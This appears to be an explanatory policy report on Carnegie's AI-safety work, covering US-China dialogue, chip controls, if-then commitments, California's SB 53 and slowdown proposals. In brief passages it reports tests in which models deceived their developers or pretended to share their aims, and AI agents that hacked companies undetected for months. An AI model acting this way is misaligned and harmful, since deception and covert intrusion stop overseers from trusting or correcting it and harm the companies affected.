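CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government, whereas the British and American institutes test frontier models. Some of CnAISDA's members also run tests, but their quality is uncertain. Singer and colleagues think its experts sincerely worry about catastrophe, but that Beijing backed them largely to gain a seat in international discussions. The study explains who speaks for China on AI safety, but gives little reason to think these experts can restrain a Chinese developer.

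Signs of concern have multiplied since then. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a count by the research group Concordia AI reported in a Jewish World Review column. In November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing AI development. Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs (2026).

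In September China's foreign ministry dismissed an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that proposed slowing AI development as "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argue that Beijing was mostly responding to what Amodei said about China. He had also called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. When Sam Altman of OpenAI and more than a thousand employees of AI companies said in June and July that safety might require slowing down, the Chinese government did not comment.

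Outside government, Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang found skepticism rather than rejection. Many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan unworkable. In private, some influential policy experts showed interest in a slowdown as one possible response to growing risks, though outsiders cannot check how widespread that interest is. Public statements since then have been less receptive. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that senior Chinese advisers rejected the American calls at a Hong Kong forum on December 2. One of them, Gao Wen, said "Development is paramount," although he had warned in 2021 of catastrophe from AI.

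### What the two governments should talk about

Carnegie's China specialists have therefore asked for modest talks. Washington and Beijing held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024, but it achieved little. Singer (2026) recounts in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. He thought talks had a better chance in May 2026, partly because Shanghai AI Lab had begun testing models for extreme risks and, according to an Anthropic cofounder, was getting results similar to Anthropic's.

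Singer wants the two governments to compare testing methods, such as how to organize a red team. He says they should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from a model, or the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into one. He thinks American AI companies should help decide what can be shared, though officials should remember that the companies have their own interests.

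Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) expects each country to reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other does. Talks can improve this work and let each side see what the other is doing. Without that knowledge, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win the race. Some safety techniques also make a model more capable. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a method would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, America should probably want even an adversary to have it. Track 2 dialogues can cover less sensitive subjects.

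Singer had earlier placed some hope in the international AI summits. In January 2025 he suggested that more Chinese companies might sign the Seoul commitments at the next summit, in Paris, so that industry promises could serve as "temporary scaffolding" until governments agreed on something firmer. At the Paris summit, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration, which China signed. By 2026 the main venue for talks was Trump's meetings with Xi.

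| Meeting in 2026 | What came of it on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to hold a government dialogue |
| Washington, September | A named "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel for reporting incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Agreement, according to US officials, on human involvement in military decisions and on unspecified "joint guardrails" |

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, by the think tank SCSP (2026), observed that neither government agreed in September to slow anything down. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Singer and Sheehan had requested something close to this. But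 a week later, before the talks, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent also announced the understanding on military decisions. The understanding appears to go beyond the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. China's short account of the Shenzhen meeting adds little detail.

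Critics within Carnegie think this is far too little. Jeffrey Prescott, who writes for Carnegie's American Statecraft Program, warned in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026) that the September summit might go down as a "fatal blunder". He pointed out that the hotline might amount to Bessent and a Chinese vice premier picking up their phones. He and Sheehan both see value in parallel action, but Sheehan is more patient with a dialogue that produces no binding agreement.

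Other critics oppose any cooperation with Beijing. In Senate testimony, the journalist Geoffrey Cain (2023) called it "mind-boggling" that OpenAI's Altman would seek China's help with AI guardrails, given that the party has built a vast AI surveillance system. Another worry is that technical exchanges could pass American know-how to a rival. Sheehan would limit what the Americans share to address this worry, and his answer to critics of cooperation doesn't rely on trusting Beijing. He argues that officials who have thought hard about a danger reveal this in conversation, even if nobody believes their promises. This is plausible for individual officials, but a well-briefed delegation could still give a misleading picture of what Chinese laboratories do. Sheehan also concedes that understanding a risk doesn't guarantee action.

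Singer and Sheehan agree with many of these critics about chips. Both reject any deal in which Washington relaxes its export controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. Sheehan would leave the talks if Beijing wanted only looser controls, because he thinks a government that adopts safeguards as a concession will not implement them well.

### Chips, cloud computing and decoupling

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Developers need thousands of these chips to train a frontier model, and Nvidia, an American company, designs the best of them. Supporters say the controls slow Chinese military and commercial AI and preserve an American lead. Opponents say the controls cost American companies sales and push China to make its own chips. The controls also make safety talks harder, as the meeting in Geneva showed.

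Supporters and opponents of the chip controls both cited DeepSeek as evidence. The company reported training its V3 model on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, a weaker type that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 controls and Washington banned a year later. Opponents took this as proof that clever engineers could work around a shortage. But DeepSeek had bought useful American chips while it was still legal, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo, not money. Sheehan admires what Chinese researchers have done with far less computing power, but he also thinks America's greater supply of chips and capital helped its companies regain some of their advantage over the following year.

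In *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, a framework published in April 2022, before the chip controls, Bateman described three camps in Washington: "restrictionists", who want to cut most technological ties with China; "cooperationists", who want to keep most of them; and centrists, whom he joined. He accepted that some separation was necessary but wanted the government to say what each restriction was for and whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. He also put great weight on investing in American technology, which does not depend on holding China back. He saw TikTok as a possible channel for propaganda and data collection, and thought Washington should weigh those risks against the drawbacks of restricting it.

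When the Biden administration announced the October 2022 controls, Bateman wrote in *Foreign Policy* that the restrictionists had won. He feared that Washington was now trying to hold back China's technological development in general, with little thought for the consequences.

Winter-Levy has concentrated on what the controls mean for other countries. His October 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The Emerging Age of AI Diplomacy", examines the Gulf states, which have money and energy for enormous data centers and close ties to both Washington and Beijing. They may turn to Chinese suppliers if the United States refuses them chips, but if it sells freely, the technology may leak to China and autocratic governments will gain control of an important resource. Whereas Bateman started by asking whether a restriction was worth having, Winter-Levy treated the controls as leverage and wanted Washington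 to use its temporary dominance in chips to bargain for security conditions.

Cloud computing, which Noah Tan has studied for Carnegie, opens another gap in the controls because a Chinese company can rent time on a chip in Malaysia instead of importing one. Closing that gap would make the controls more effective. The case for leaving it open is that rented chips stay outside China, where a provider can watch for suspicious use and cut off a customer, and that a company without access to American hardware has more reason to buy from Huawei.

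In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a much more powerful chip than the H800, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. But in November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened controls on cloud access. Data centers anywhere in the world now need a license for advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department also extended license requirements to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for many American-owned buyers.

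The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The two leaders did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

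## Rules for frontier AI, from if-then commitments to California law

The red lines that companies accepted at the Seoul summit are one form of if-then commitment, a promise that if an AI model shows a specified dangerous ability, then specified safeguards must be in place. Karnofsky (2024) explained the idea to policymakers in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, written while a visiting scholar at Carnegie. A year later, California passed the first American law that requires large AI developers to publish such promises and keep them. Singer was a lead writer of the report behind that law.

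### How an if-then commitment works

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The dangerous ability, which he calls a tripwire, is being able to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare.

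The most direct test would be to give such people basic equipment and the model, and see whether they succeed more often than a group without the model, but nobody could run that safely. Researchers can approximate it by having volunteers work with a harmless pathogen, or by having a human expert play the AI over chat to learn where novices get stuck. In 2024 most testers used a much simpler method and asked the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering questions is easier than guiding someone through laboratory work, so a model that does badly is probably not dangerous, but a good score is much less conclusive.

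Once a model reaches the tripwire, its developer needs two safeguards. One must reliably stop determined users from getting the advice out of the model, and the other must make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that lacks these safeguards may not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky says this probably means pausing development when tests show that the tripwire is near.

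If-then commitments appeal to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous, because the commitments require safeguards if dangerous capabilities appear and little more than testing until then.

Karnofsky had helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and had privately urged companies to adopt it. He disclosed in the essay that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He had also sat on OpenAI's board after Open Philanthropy, which he then led, gave OpenAI $30 million. The essay came out under Carnegie California, the Endowment's West Coast program, so it is not TIA work, although Karnofsky thanked Bateman for help with it.

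### Could a chatbot help build a biological weapon?

In 2024 Karnofsky thought that even the best models probably could not, and cited a RAND study that found no meaningful increase in the risk of a biological attack. More worryingly, students in a classroom exercise at MIT used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and got protocols for making them. The exercise showed that chatbots would give out the information, but the students did not have to make anything work in a laboratory. By September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California was citing several apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products.

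TIA's staff list describes only one researcher, the visiting scholar Lucas Fluegel, as working on biotechnology. He studies what advances in the field mean for international governance and stability. Charlet, TIA's first director, warned in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018 that gene editing could make biological weapons easier to develop.

### Have companies kept their promises?

Karnofsky anticipated most of the objections to if-then commitments. One is that tests may miss an ability that appears when someone prompts the model differently or gives it better tools. He proposes having skilled researchers try hard to draw out a model's best performance, and requiring the safeguards while the tripwire still seems some way off. He concedes that nobody will ever fully rule out a dangerous ability.

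Companies also assess themselves. Karnofsky agreed that voluntary promises would not stop them from racing toward large profits, and wanted outside auditors first and regulation later, perhaps within about two years. Auditors have been slow to gain access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments did not make extensive use of a company's non-public information, as audits in older industries normally do.

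Finally, a company can rewrite its promises. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI* (Karnofsky 2024) defends releasing safety policies early and revising them, as companies do with their products. It also suggests an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. Such a clause is reasonable for one company, but if every company has one, a single reckless developer can release them all from their commitments.

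Since then, the commitments have led companies to test their models and add protections, but the promise to stop has proved much weaker. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, which is how Karnofsky wanted the system to work. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, publicly defended the change.

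A LessWrong post, *retroactive if then commitments*, makes a harsher criticism. It lists tripwires that people might have written in 2020, such as a model that deceives its developers or pretends to share their aims. The post argues that models have since done or nearly done everything on the list, so companies should pause now. The list benefits from hindsight, since nobody signed it, but it shows how easily people get used to behavior that would once have alarmed them.

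### The California report and SB 53

In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut a model down. Newsom then asked three people to propose a better approach: Cuéllar, Carnegie's president and a former justice of the state's supreme court; the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Singer and Stanford's Rishi Bommasani were the lead writers of their proposal.

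The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on June 17, 2025. It took no position on any bill. Its motto was "trust but verify." It argued that developers know their models best, so the state should make them disclose what they know and let outsiders check it. The report compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which hid their own research on cancer. It also cited an index that gave major developers an average score of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks.

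The report also described tests in which models deceived their developers. In a CalMatters story carried by Pasadena Now, Singer said the tests showed how fast the technology was moving but did not show an immediate risk. Wiener then had a new bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and his office was considering which of the report's recommendations to add to it. Newsom signed the expanded bill, SB 53, on September 29, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

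Most of the law's duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with over 10^26 computing operations. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

| The report's advice | What SB 53 does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
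| Disclose safety practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they choose its standards | Adopted |
| Disclose how developers protect model weights | The framework must cover this | Adopted |
| Disclose tests before release, including how rigorous and independent outside tests were | Large developers must summarize the results and say how far outsiders took part | Mostly adopted |
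| Encourage independent risk assessment and protect outside researchers from legal threats | Requires no audits and gives researchers no protection | Left out |
| Protect whistleblowers, and consider including contractors and dangers that break no law | Covers catastrophic dangers that break no law, but only for employees who work on safety risks | Weakened |
| Collect incident reports, mandatory from developers and voluntary from users | Does both, but most types of incident count only if they have caused harm | Adopted narrowly |
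| Set thresholds that match the law's purpose and are easy to update | A state department recommends changes each year, but only the legislature can make them | Weakened |
| Disclose where training data comes from and how people use the models | Has no such requirement | Left out |

Several of these gaps opened late in the process. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, lists changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents. Legislators removed audits that would have started in 2030, took out protection for contractors and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch", but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, and three other business groups wanted more amendments. Anthropic supported the bill.

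Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, warned that the high bar for reporting incidents could leave governments with too little information to prevent future harm. But the legislators had some support for their choice, because the report that Singer had helped write advised the state to start with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms.

Some scholars think such disclosure rules produce "transparency washing", in which companies publish more but change little. In response, the report argued that journalists, researchers and officials can act on what companies publish, and that outsiders must also be able to verify it. SB 53 kept the disclosure but dropped most of the verification, so the criticism applies more to the law than to the report.

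In one respect, the law strengthened the if-then commitments that companies had already made. A large developer must publish a framework stating which abilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. The developer can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within thirty days.

### How much credit belongs to Carnegie?

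The evidence that legislators used the report is unusually direct. The law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), name it, and the committee analysis quotes it at length to justify several provisions. But many of the ideas were older. SB 1047 already included safety protocols, whistleblower protections and a threshold of 10^26 operations, and Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as writing companies' voluntary commitments into law. The report probably mattered most because it showed which parts of the vetoed bill Newsom could accept.

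Four of its 23 contributors had Carnegie affiliations, and most of the others came from Stanford. They all wrote in their own capacity. Carnegie's page for Bommasani and colleagues is labeled Carnegie California, not TIA. SB 53 was therefore not a TIA project, although Cuéllar and Singer influenced the law and TIA employed one of them.

Singer was later lead writer of *Trust but Verify: Implementing Frontier AI Policy in California and Beyond*, according to the Carnegie Endowment's page *Scott Singer*. Judging by its title, the paper covers how to put the first report's principles into practice.

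The compromise in SB 53 lasted about a year. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law creating a system for certifying independent organizations that check AI models for safety. On September 18 he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which asked for stronger measures within two months, including a "kill switch" for frontier models. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) pointed out that this revived part of the bill Newsom had vetoed. The order cited AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. These incidents seem to have changed Newsom's mind more than any report did.

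The state published its answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. It recommends that:

- the state set minimum safety standards, with independent checks during training, development and use;
- companies report more kinds of incident;
- the state be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model;
- the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

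Singer's Carnegie biography says he "helped conceive and draft" this report. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists four expert advisers, but not Singer. He may have worked on the text without being a formal adviser, but the public evidence for his role is the Carnegie biography.

None of these recommendations is law yet. Newsom's successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly with the legislature from January and said AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). That page collects only praise, but one supporter, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, noted that the report leaves open who will choose and pay the independent checkers. This matters because a checker that a company can hire and fire has a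 reason to go easy on it.

### Definitions, open models and standards

Several shorter Carnegie publications deal with problems that any AI law runs into, starting with how to define AI. Matt O'Shaughnessy, then a visiting fellow, argued in October 2022 that a definition limited to newer techniques can miss a simple formula that unfairly denies someone a benefit, while a broad one can include ordinary software. He wanted lawmakers to fit the definition to the harm they hoped to prevent. The EU later dropped the list of techniques from its draft AI Act and defined AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. SB 53 uses nearly the same words, and uses computing power and revenue to decide which companies it covers.

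That shortcut can miss risky models. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that DeepSeek's models fell below the computing threshold, even though US government tests had found them far easier to manipulate than comparable American models. DeepSeek also publishes its weights, so anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards.

*Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a July 2024 paper by Bateman and many coauthors, addressed such releases. The group included people from companies that publish model weights and companies that do not. They found that the dispute between supporters and opponents of open models was fading, and that the useful questions were which models are too risky to release and how to tell. Two months later, Karnofsky took the similar view that some dangers might justify tighter security at a company but not the loss of open models, which have large benefits for research and competition.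 SB 53 makes no exception for open models, whereas the EU's AI Act exempts them from some duties unless they pose systemic risk.

Hadrien Pouget studied how the EU would turn its AI Act into instructions that engineers can follow. The Act requires qualities such as accuracy and robustness but leaves the details to technical standards. In January 2023 Pouget warned in *Lawfare* that these standards did not exist and that researchers did not yet know how to measure some of the required qualities. The standards bodies later missed their deadlines, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready.

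In May 2023 Pouget and O'Shaughnessy predicted that American AI policy would remain a mix of narrow laws and separate decisions by federal agencies. President Biden tried to coordinate the agencies with an executive order that October, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Congress has still not passed a general AI law, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Singer and Phillips-Robins had hoped for more cooperation between the federal government and the states. They thought Congress could build on a clause in SB 53 that lets companies satisfy California's incident-reporting rules by following equivalent federal ones, but so far there is little federal regulation to which California could defer.

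### What slowing AI development would take

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development of frontier AI. Three days later, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) explained why agreeing to a slowdown would be easier than carrying it out.

Leicht thinks the companies must first decide what they are slowing. They could limit the abilities of new models, the computing power they use for research, or the share of their resources they devote to building new systems. Amodei had offered a plan, but Leicht saw little serious response from the rest of the industry. The companies would then need a way to check on one another. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, who would be independent inspectors with access to a company's internal models, records and messages. Singer cautioned that the science of verification is young and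 that nobody yet knows which checks are technically possible.

The government would also have to help. Antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to slow down, and Leicht warned that if even one major developer refused, the risk would be almost as high as before. He wanted Washington to remove the legal barriers, make the agreement binding and eventually extend it abroad. Trump had shown no interest, and Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time. Beijing had also rejected the idea, though Singer thought its position might change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

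California's November recommendations would provide part of what Leicht described, including independent checks inside the companies and a possible cap on recursive self-improvement. They would not bring in foreign developers, and a state cannot make an international agreement for the federal government.
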